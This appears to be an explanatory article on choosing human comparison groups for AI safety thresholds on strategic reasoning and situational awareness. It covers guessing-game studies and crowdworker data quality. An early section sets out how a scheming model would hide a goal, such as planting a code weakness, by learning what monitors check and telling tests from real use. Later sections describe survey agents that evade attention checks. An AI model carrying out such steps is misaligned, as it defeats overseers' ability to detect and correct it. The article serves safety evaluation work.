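# Choosing the human comparison group for tests of strategic reasoning and situational awareness in AI

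## What is being compared when an AI is measured against people?

AI developers test their models for abilities that could make them dangerous, and often compare the results with people's. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety document for one of the company's language models, compares the model with experts in biology and with a human professional in cyber security. Such comparisons rely on a *human baseline*, which consists of the scores people get on a test that an AI also takes and the conditions under which they took it. The people whose scores are used for the comparison are the *reference population*. The choice of this group matters a lot because an AI can score below one group and above another with the same answers.

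The comparison matters most when a developer attaches a consequence to the result. A *threshold* is the score at which developers treat an AI as having a capability that matters for safety, and crossing it usually triggers something, such as closer monitoring or tighter security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, uses the word more broadly. It covers limits on the computation used to train a model, on the estimated probability and size of harm, and on what the model can do. Limits on what a model can do, called capability thresholds, were the most common in early 2025 for practical reasons. Computation is easy to count but a poor proxy for danger. Risk is much closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it for AI the way aviation regulators estimate catastrophic failures per flight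 hour. Companies usually state a capability threshold as a sentence in their safety frameworks, so anyone applying it needs a test and a score on that test.

Choosing a human comparison group is hard for strategic reasoning and situational awareness. *Strategic reasoning* means choosing actions based on what others know, want and will do. *Situational awareness* is an AI's ability to discover and use relevant facts about itself and its deployment, such as who reads its output and what software it can reach. It includes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use. Safety researchers care about these abilities largely because of one scenario.

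### Why scheming requires particular abilities

*Scheming* is an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a model working on a company's software has such a goal, for example to leave a hidden weakness in the code. To keep the goal hidden, the model has to find out that engineers and monitoring programs check its work, and roughly what they check. It has to recognize when they would catch the change and when they would not, and distinguish a staged test from the real code base. It has to predict how a reviewer will read a given edit, choose one the reviewer will approve, and make it without leaving traces elsewhere. A model that fails at any of these steps either reveals its goal or never acts on it, so each step requires a capability that testers can examine separately.

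Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give a similar list of requirements for what they call strategic deception: situational awareness, goal-directed behavior and theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what someone else believes and wants. They also show why testers would rather look for abilities than for the deception itself. A model might tell a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. The statement is identical in all three cases. To show that it is strategic deception, a researcher needs evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance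 it, and chose the statement for that reason.

That evidence is hard to get, but a developer who can show that a model lacks one of the necessary abilities can set aside the question of hidden goals, at least for the scenario at hand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a threat model of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, describes specific pathways to harm, and then argues, as its first claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists weak points in the argument, including that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

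A model needs these abilities to carry out the scheme, but a model that has them may not be inclined to try. The scenario also doesn't specify how much of each ability is enough. Shi and colleagues argue that documented cases already show that current models have the abilities needed for strategic deception. One of their examples is the premeditated betrayals by CICERO, an AI that plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy. If they are right, a yes-or-no test for the abilities is of little use, and testers need to know whether a model has enough of them to get past the people and programs that oversee it. Human scores are a way to quantify how much is enough.

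### A safety level with no human group and no score

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but less than severe, including one called "Stealth and Situational Awareness".

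A model meets the definition when its instrumental reasoning, its ability to work out means to an end, gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. Once a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google, and adds protections if it judges that risk unacceptable. One such protection is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers.

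This definition includes no group of people and no score. The company is more specific elsewhere in the same document, where a model reaches the first level for automation of AI research when it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. That wording includes a reference population and a condition on cost. It also sets how good the people have to be, since "any team" includes the best one. For stealth and situational awareness, the company uses only the words "enough" and "basic" to describe the level required.

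*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the definition of this tracked level "notably vague". It objects that nobody can tell which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the level, and adds that this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The post is not an official GovAI position, but its reading of the text is hard to dispute. Google DeepMind commits to "early warning evaluations", which test how close a model is to a level. For critical levels, it also sets alert thresholds slightly below the level that prompt a closer look. The framework provides no such thresholds for tracked levels, and the company concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

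Under "Loss of Control", Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the framework's only tracked level in that area, Stealth and Situational Awareness. So the company has some way of deciding whether a model reaches that level. But an outsider with only the framework could not say in advance what result would put a model over the threshold. Advance notice is a large part of what thresholds are for, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that without predefined ones, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

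Read literally, the phrase "cannot rule out" requires evidence that the model is safe. If a test is too weak to settle the matter, or if the model may have recognised it as a test, the model counts as having reached the level. This rule is cautious, but evaluators still need to decide what result would be low enough to rule out the danger.

The definition could arguably leave people out. Control depends on whether a model can defeat the oversight it actually faces, and a developer could test that directly by setting the model against the real monitors, without testing any people. This is probably the better test where a developer can do it well. But much of the available evidence comes from simpler proxies, such as games and question sets, and a raw score on a proxy means little without human scores to compare it with.

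### The guessing game

In the *guessing game*, every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to a set fraction of the average, usually 2/3, wins. If the average guess is 60, the target is 40. Players need no knowledge of the world. The right number depends entirely on what the other players will do, so the game tests strategic reasoning and little else.

*Level-k reasoning* is a model of how people with limited foresight might play it. A level-0 player does not think about the others at all. Such players might name numbers at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best responds with two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names 22.2; a level-3 player names 14.8. In general, a level-k player best responds to players of level k-1, which gives

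guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

The formula holds when the group is large enough that one player's guess hardly moves the average. As k grows, the guess shrinks toward 0, which is the game's equilibrium because no player can do better by guessing another number when everyone else guesses 0.

Solving the formula for k converts a guess into a depth of reasoning, k = ln(guess/50) / ln(2/3). A guess of 25 gives about 1.7, between the first and second levels. This number reflects both the player's own reasoning ability and what the player expects of everyone else, and a single round cannot separate the two, whether the player is a person or an AI. For example, a player who could easily follow the reasoning down to 0 may expect everyone else to stop at level 1, and will then correctly guess 22.2.

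### Four choices behind every threshold

Anyone who wants to use the guessing game to decide whether an AI reasons strategically "at human level" has to make four choices: the population, the test conditions, the scoring rule, and the statistic taken from the scores. Written out,

threshold = statistic of { score(i) : person i from the population, tested under the stated conditions }

and the AI crosses the threshold when its own score, under the same rule, is at least as high.

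*The population* is the group of people who play. *The test conditions* include the prize, the time limit, whether players have met the game before and whether they may talk to each other. These conditions apply to the AI too, and they can easily make the comparison lopsided. In its own evaluations, Google DeepMind tries to give models appropriate supporting software, computing time and other aids to see what people could get out of a model in practice. That is sensible for estimating danger, but if the human scores come from people who spent two minutes on the task for a small fee, the test compares an AI near its best with people who may be capable of much better results.

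*The scoring rule* turns a guess into a score, and at least three rules are reasonable for the guessing game. A tester could reward closeness to 0, which is the equilibrium, depth, using the formula above, or closeness to the number that actually wins in a particular room. Who counts as good at the game depends on the rule. In a room full of level-1 players the target is 22.2, so an AI that names 0 gets a perfect score under the first rule and a poor one under the third. For scheming, the third rule seems nearest to what matters, since a schemer has to predict its actual overseers, who may not be perfectly rational.

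*The statistic* reduces many scores to one number, which could be the mean, the median, a percentile such as the 90th, or the best performer's score. The choice matters because, when depth is the scoring rule, a single player who names 0 has infinite depth and makes the group's mean infinite, while the median barely changes. The top score in a sample also tends to rise as the sample grows, so beating the best of ten people is much easier for an AI than beating the best of a thousand from the same population.

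A claim that an AI is "better than humans" at some task leaves all four choices unstated. How much each choice changes the result has to be measured.

### Four groups of people

Most candidates for a reference population fall into four groups. *Laypeople* are members of the general public with no special preparation, such as newspaper readers who send in a guess to a competition. *Crowdworkers* do short paid tasks through an online platform, such as playing one round of the guessing game between two surveys. *Domain experts* have training in the subject of the test, as a game theorist does for a strategic game. *Adversarial professionals* are people whose job is to outthink opponents, such as poker professionals, negotiators and intelligence officers.

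The groups overlap, partly because the labels describe different things. "Crowdworker" describes how a researcher found someone, "domain expert" describes what the person has studied, and "adversarial professional" describes what the person does for a living. Most crowdworkers are laypeople in game theory, but some have economics degrees. Many poker professionals have studied game theory and would also count as experts in the guessing game. Expertise also depends on the test, since a game theorist who knows the equilibrium may be a layperson in a hostage negotiation. If a study describes its participants only as "crowdworkers", readers therefore can't tell how much they knew about the game beforehand.

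## What do crowdworkers and the general public tell us?

Researchers who want scores from ordinary adults can sample the population or hire crowdworkers. For a *representative sample*, they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, and try to persuade them to take part. A crowdworker sample contains only people who opened an account on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific and then chose the task. Pollsters call this an *opt-in* sample. Some vendors set quotas so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and a few other traits, but everyone in it still opted in.

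PRRI, an American polling organization, says that online polls based on random samples of addresses are expensive because they require offline sampling and keeping panel members engaged. It describes opt-in surveys as considerably cheaper but uneven in quality.

The extra money for a random sample lets a researcher estimate how all adults would score, with a margin of error, although people who refuse to take part can still distort the estimate. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which advises against calling volunteer panels representative and considers a margin of sampling error for them misleading. An "average human" score on an AI benchmark may therefore describe only the crowdworkers who took the test. Crowdworker scores can still show, for example, which of two tests the same pool of workers finds harder.

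Quotas reduce the difference between online samples and the general public but don't remove it. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared samples with a total of 13,053 respondents. The samples with quotas were more representative, in demographics and in other ways, but their respondents often gave less valid answers, by measures such as attention, effort and honesty.

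### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a specific version of the general public as the reference population. The framework, written at Google DeepMind, is meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence, so it sets no safety threshold. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning and social cognition. A large sample of people would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, the researchers would then calculate the percentage of those people that the AI outperforms.

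The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school degree). Burnell and colleagues would sample widely to cover the full range of human ability. They set minimums for age and schooling because they also want to know how an AI would cope with real situations, which call on abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education.

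Crowdworkers and the general public are a sensible comparison group if the worry is a model that misleads ordinary users, but a poor one for rare adversarial skill. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 is exceptionally good at deceiving people or at catching deception. A random sample of 1,000 then has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Including one wouldn't change much, because an AI reaches the 99th percentile of that sample by beating 990 people, however much better the other ten are.

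Burnell and colleagues concede that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human capabilities, and they would want further scrutiny of any AI that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A stronger test would require the AI to match the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around the top score is hard to quantify. They also find large gaps in existing tests of social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). These are two of the faculties closest to strategic reasoning and situational awareness.

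### One crowdworker baseline, step by step

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tests how language models handle conflicts between a company's rules and its business goals. It measures strategic reasoning less directly than the guessing game does, but it shows most of the decisions involved in creating a crowdworker baseline.

In one scenario, a large client threatens to cancel its subscription unless the company builds a custom feature, which company policy forbids. The respondent can comply with the policy, deviate from it, or escalate the decision to a superior. An AI model generated 50 such situations in each of four fields (hiring, customer support, advertising and finance), and people reviewed them. Each situation comes in six versions, one plain and five with an added pressure to break the rule, such as a private order from an executive or a bonus for the employee, for a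 total of 1,200 scenarios.

To obtain human scores, Kawarada and colleagues recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, excluding students and full-time homemakers. The workers read the same instructions as the models. The researchers mixed in dummy scenarios that told workers which action to select, and discarded all responses from anyone who selected a different action. Seven workers judged each scenario, which gave 8,400 decisions.

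Agreement among the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kawarada and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas without a correct answer, so they compare the spread of human choices with that of a model's choices. Careless clicking would also produce a low alpha, but it can't be the whole explanation. Workers complied in 71.8% of plain scenarios but only 42% to 52% of those with an added pressure, so many of them must have read the text.

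The clearest difference between people and models appeared when breaking the rule would benefit the employee personally. Crowdworkers deviated in 20.1% of those scenarios, compared with 10.9% of the plain ones, while leading models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 deviated in 4% or fewer. This is decent evidence about crowdworkers who read Japanese, the language of the benchmark, but weaker evidence about managers. Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge that specialized professionals facing real consequences might choose differently.

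Recruitment limits like these are also hard to enforce. *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)* lists false claims to have rare traits among the risks of crowdwork. Its example is managerial hiring experience, which would be relevant to a quarter of GAIN's scenarios. The GAIN researchers don't report the platform, rate of pay or number of excluded workers for their baseline, so another team would struggle to reproduce it.

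### Inattention, exclusion and self-selection

Careless answers pull an average toward whatever random clicking would give. Suppose that 90% of the players in a guessing game reason at level 2 and name 22.2, while the other 10% pick numbers at random and average 50. The group's mean is

0.9 × 22.2 + 0.1 × 50 = 25.0

which converts to a depth of about 1.7 instead of 2. Ten percent is realistic. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik puts the junk in online data at 5% to 10%, depending on the platform.

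Careless answers also make differences between conditions look smaller. If a tenth of GAIN's human answers were random picks among the three actions, the attentive workers' deviation rate would have risen from 8.4% to 18.6% when they stood to gain, a somewhat larger increase than GAIN measured.

Attention checks remove some of this noise, but the researcher has to decide how many failures to tolerate. In *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*, a replication of an experiment on climate projections, 66.7% of respondents passed the easiest of three checks, 42.8% passed the hardest, and 35.8% passed all three. Strict and lenient exclusion rules would probably produce different averages on a reasoning test, since people who read instructions carefully are likely to read the questions carefully too. A strict rule gives a better idea of what people can do when they try, but the people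 who remain are less typical of the group that signed up. Moderate checking may avoid most of this problem. In the comparison of nine opt-in samples, two attention checks early in a study improved the answers without making the sample less representative.

The exclusion rule should also treat people and models alike. GAIN discarded all of a worker's answers if they failed a check, but let a model retry a scenario if its answer was unreadable.

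Self-selection happens before any of this, and checks inside the survey cannot correct for people who never opened it. A listing that advertises a strategy game will attract people who like strategy games. A bonus for good answers, or experience of similar studies, may affect both who signs up and how they play.

### Differences between platforms

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and a pool of university students. The attention checks included a question about color blindness that listed a nonexistent type among the answers, and the multiplication problem 3 × 4. Prolific and CloudResearch provided better data than the other three.

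*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, covered a wider range of platforms, with 5,200 respondents from ten. Companies that run their own panels supplied better human data than marketplaces that resell access to others' panels. Their panels cost more per respondent but the least per answer of adequate quality. Prolific, which runs its own panel, paid for the study and employs Gordon, so the ranking deserves some caution, though it fits the earlier comparison.

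Some of the poor data comes from people who are not who the researcher thinks they are. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of bad data. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% of these workers used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, and that video interviews found people who spoke little or no English. In a supposedly American baseline for a negotiation test, such workers would score badly for reasons unrelated to negotiation.

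### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

On a test with right answers, inattention lowers the human average, while help from a capable chatbot raises it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured chatbot use among crowdworkers about six months after ChatGPT came out. They paid 44 MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to distinguish older, human-written summaries from ChatGPT's. It flagged 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was tiny, and the researchers chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so fewer workers may use one in a game where the answer is a single number. But *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the task with 168 Prolific workers and estimated that about a third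 had used a language model.

Newer evidence is suggestive but less precise. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them probably had innocent reasons, but one participant submitted an answer saying that its writer didn't experience confusion the way humans do, which suggests that an LLM wrote it.

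The effect on a baseline depends on how good the chatbot is. If a share c of the answers comes from an AI,

measured average = (1 − c) × unaided human average + c × AI average

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), Prolific participants answered 66% of yes-or-no reasoning questions correctly. In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's, which raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Those models were right only 63% to 73% of the time. If participants copied 30% of their answers from a model that gets 95% right, a true human average of 66% would be measured as 74.7%.

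For a safety threshold, workers' use of AI is a worse error than inattention because it moves the human score toward the AI's. If every worker pasted in answers from the model under test, that model could never look better than people. The two errors can also cancel out and leave a plausible average. The spread of scores would still be wrong, since AI-written answers tend to resemble each other, and this would distort any threshold based on a percentile.

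### AI agents that take the survey themselves

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built to complete surveys without human help. The agent uses OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It pauses as if to read, moves the mouse and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

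The agent also adjusts its performance to match the person it is imitating. It answered a question about US state capitals correctly 95.5% of the time when its assigned persona had a postgraduate degree, and 30.0% of the time when the persona had not finished high school. A researcher therefore couldn't find such agents by looking for suspiciously high scores. Each one would add to the data a model's estimate of how well a certain kind of person does on the test.

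*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers developed attention checks to catch human error. Strict checks can make contamination by agents worse. If 10 of 100 respondents are agents that pass every check, and only 35.8% of the people pass, as in the climate study, about 32 people and 10 agents remain. This raises the agents' share from 10% to 24%.

Agents can do this, but that doesn't mean many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a platform, where an agent needs a credible account history and must pass identity and device checks. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair.

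Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common it is for AI agents to answer online surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Only five of the tests caught many agents while flagging few people. One of these analyzes typing, and others hide instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. The researchers then ran the five tests on seven platforms.

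| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Gordon and colleagues found far fewer agents, at most 1% on every platform except MTurk, where they found 11% to 16%. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted, since a person who pastes in text can fail the tests that Zhang and colleagues used. Gordon's team also recruited only people with high approval ratings. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check Prolific's detector because the company hasn't released it. Zhang's broader count is more useful for a human baseline,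 because an AI answer contaminates the score whether a person or an agent submitted it.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to ask people not to use AI and make it inconvenient. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6% used a language model when nothing discouraged them. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers told workers directly not to use one and showed the text as an image, which prevents copying. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made almost no difference. The direct request also led the human-written summaries to keep fewer of the important keywords. Showing the text as an image is now less effective, because chatbots can read screenshots.

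Removing the responses that detection tests flag can at least partly correct a survey's average. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result. But the tests may miss someone who uses a chatbot for only some of the answers, and they never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so for now its expense protects researchers more than the tests do.

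In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest recruiting in two stages: a broad first study, then a main study open only to people who gave good data in the first. This should reduce careless and automated answers, but it filters participants even more heavily than a single set of attention checks does.

Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions, in which people answer aloud over video, to be the most secure option but also the one that takes the most staff time. The expense is probably justified for a safety threshold. Crowdwork's main attraction is that it provides thousands of answers cheaply, but a threshold based on an average doesn't need that many. With 200 people, the standard error of a percentage is at most 3.5 points, well below the shift of almost 9 points that copied answers caused in the example above.

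## Do specialists reason further ahead than laypeople in strategic games?

Game theorists reason further ahead in the guessing game than most other groups. Their lead is large over ordinary students, but smaller and less certain over newspaper readers who chose to enter a competition. Reasoning further ahead doesn't always help a player win, because the winning number depends on what everyone else guesses.

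### Newspaper readers, students and game theorists

In 1997, economists ran the guessing game as a prize competition in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. Nearly 7,900 readers entered, and they had one to two weeks to decide. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2002) compares their guesses with those of students and game theorists.

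In all three competitions, the most popular guesses were around 33 (level 1), around 22 (level 2) and at the equilibrium. There was a smaller peak near level 3, but none between there and the equilibrium, and Nagel and colleagues found nobody whose comments described stopping after exactly four steps. People who got as far as the second or third step seem to have noticed the pattern and reasoned straight to the equilibrium.

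To estimate how many people reasoned at each level, the researchers modeled the guesses as a mixture of five distributions. Three were bell curves for levels 1, 2 and 3, the fourth was a bell curve for guesses close to 0, and the fifth represented random guessing across the whole range.

| Group | People | Random | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
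| Students in class | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students at home | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Game theorists | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The last column includes guesses a few points above the equilibrium. Only 20% to 40% of the theorists chose exactly 0, depending on the session, and about 13% of newspaper readers chose the equilibrium itself.

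The label "game theorists" is loose, since the group includes 54 undergraduates from a game theory class in Bonn, who had three weeks to submit a number. About half of these students chose a number at or near 0, so a single course may be enough to produce guesses like those of experts. The groups also differed in how much time they had and what they could win, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

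The newspaper readers are unusual laypeople too. Nagel and colleagues presume that the *Financial Times* entrants were mostly business people and economists, and that the *Spektrum* entrants were scientists. The average guess in the *Financial Times* was 18.9, slightly below the 19.1 in a very similar sample of game theorists. The *Financial Times* rules included an example in which the winning number was 20, which may have nudged readers toward low numbers.

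Individuals within each group vary a lot. Based on the shares in the table, and counting random guessing as the lowest level, a randomly chosen newspaper reader would reason at a higher level than a randomly chosen theorist about 24% of the time. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) draws on a large student sample of 78,657 players from an online platform for classroom experiments, who took part in eight games including this one. Their choices also varied substantially, with spikes at particular values.

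### Average thinking steps by group

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, summarize each group with one number. Their model resembles level-k reasoning but makes players less naive about each other. In level-k reasoning, a level-3 player assumes that everyone else is at level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes three steps of thinking knows the relative proportions of players who take zero, one and two steps. The player's only mistake is to assume that nobody else takes three or more.

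The shares of players who take each number of steps follow a Poisson distribution,

share taking k steps = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the group's average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps and guess at random, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player thinks that the room consists only of the first two types, in the proportion 40 to 60, and so expects an average of

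0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40

and names 26.7. A three-step player names 23.9. In a large group, the guesses of players who take still more steps level off near 22.3. This is two thirds of the group's actual average, 33.5, so the deepest thinkers in this model end up near the winning number and not near 0.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps, for many groups by matching the model's predicted average guess to each group's actual average. A value of 1.5 fits the data from many games, but the estimates vary widely between groups.

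| Group | People | Average guess | Average steps (τ) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board members | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.8 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.5 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 0.6–1.7 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.4–3.5 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 |
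| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.8–4.7 |

Professional success on its own doesn't seem to help. The chief executives did about as well as the 80-year-olds, although 20 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Caltech students, who are good at mathematics but mostly not specialists in strategy, had a higher estimate than the economics PhDs. Camerer and colleagues suggest that skill and training make each step of thinking easier, which would explain why portfolio managers, Caltech students and game theorists are near the bottom of the table.

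The theorists have the highest estimate, but its interval includes the newspaper readers' 3.0. The figures for these two groups come from essentially the same experiments that Nagel and colleagues analyzed, so they don't independently confirm the earlier comparison. Each τ is calculated from an average guess, so it cannot show whether the chief executives failed to think ahead or thought ahead but expected the others not to.

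### With two players, zero cannot lose

A two-player version of the game removes that ambiguity, because the lower guess always wins. The average of two guesses is halfway between them, so a target of two thirds of that average is always closer to the lower one. If one player guesses 60 and the other 20, the average is 40, the target is 26.7, and 20 wins.

Zero therefore beats every guess except another 0, which it ties. This makes it *weakly dominant*, meaning that it never does worse than any other choice, whatever the opponent does, and sometimes does better. The dominance is only weak because other numbers can do equally well. For example, 0 and 10 both win against an opponent who names 50. The argument fails with three players. If they guess 0, 30 and 60, the target is 20, so 30 wins.

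In an experiment published in 2008, Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel gave the two-player game to 132 first-year students without training in game theory and 130 professionals. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose 0, according to *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025). *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, by the same three researchers (2025), gives slightly higher shares, 12% and 38%, and describes the professionals as people attending economics and psychology conferences on decision-making.

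This is better evidence of a specialist advantage than the newspaper competitions, because no belief about the opponent can justify a number above 0 for someone who wants to win. Professionals chose 0, the dominant choice, three to four times as often as students, but more than 60% of professionals missed it, even though finding it takes only one step of reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts that 78% of players would name 0, since everyone who reasons at least one step should do so. Some professionals may have misread the rules, and others may have applied what they knew about the large-group game, where a player can ignore the effect of their own guess on the average.

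A threshold based on the average expert would therefore be quite low here, while one based on the best experts would require perfect play. Choosing between the average and the best matters more here than choosing between students and professionals.

### Playing the equilibrium and winning

In a large group, a theorist who guesses 0 can easily lose to a layperson. If the average guess is 36, the target is 24, and a layperson who guesses 24 wins. Which of them ranks first therefore depends on the scoring rule.

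This is a realistic case, since the average guess was 37 or 38 among the chief executives, the German students and the 80-year-olds. The equilibrium is a poor guess even among specialists, because the target would have been about 12.7 if all 136 game theorists had played in a single game.

Many newspaper readers understood this. Nagel and colleagues randomly selected 50 *Spektrum* entrants whose comments described the reasoning down to the equilibrium. Of these, 29 named a higher number because they doubted that everyone else would reason the same way. Still, 19 of the 29 went too low, naming a number below 10 when the winning number was 14.7. The other 21 entrants named a number between 0 and 1. Nagel and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning in its own right, in which people assume that others think the way they do.

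One of the lowest entries came from a school class in Göttingen. Its students worked out that repeated multiplication by two thirds leads toward 0, then disagreed about how many readers would notice this. One student thought the readers were quite sophisticated, and the class submitted 0.0228623.

Other readers first ran a small experiment of their own, which was more useful for predicting a particular crowd than a complete analysis of the game. One ran the game in an internet newsgroup with 150 players, found that the winning number there was 14.81, and submitted 14.2, which was close to winning. In total, 21 *Spektrum* entrants reported running their own experiment first. About half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. The winning numbers in all three competitions fell in this range.

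Camerer and colleagues found something similar in other games. They calculated how much more a player would earn than the actual participants by best responding to a theory's forecast. The maximum possible gain was that of a player who knew exactly how often people chose each action. Across five sets of games, using the cognitive hierarchy forecast achieved 17% to 71% of this maximum. Using the equilibrium forecast achieved at most 39%, and in one set it reduced earnings.

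These results matter for the choice of comparison group because experts in game theory are trained to find equilibria, and that training may help them predict an overseer's actual behavior less than their scores suggest. If the dangerous ability is predicting that behavior, people with experience of the overseers could be the harder group to beat.

### Beliefs about the opponent

Specialists and laypeople guess differently partly because they play against different people. Many of the theorists in the newspaper study played at seminars against other theorists, whom they could expect to reason deeply. Testing a different population usually changes the opponents too, so the difference between two groups' average guesses reflects both their ability and their expectations about their opponents.

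Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game with a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. By the level-k formula, the average guesses correspond to reasoning depths of 1.3 and 1.9 respectively, though the students' ability to reason was presumably the same in both games.

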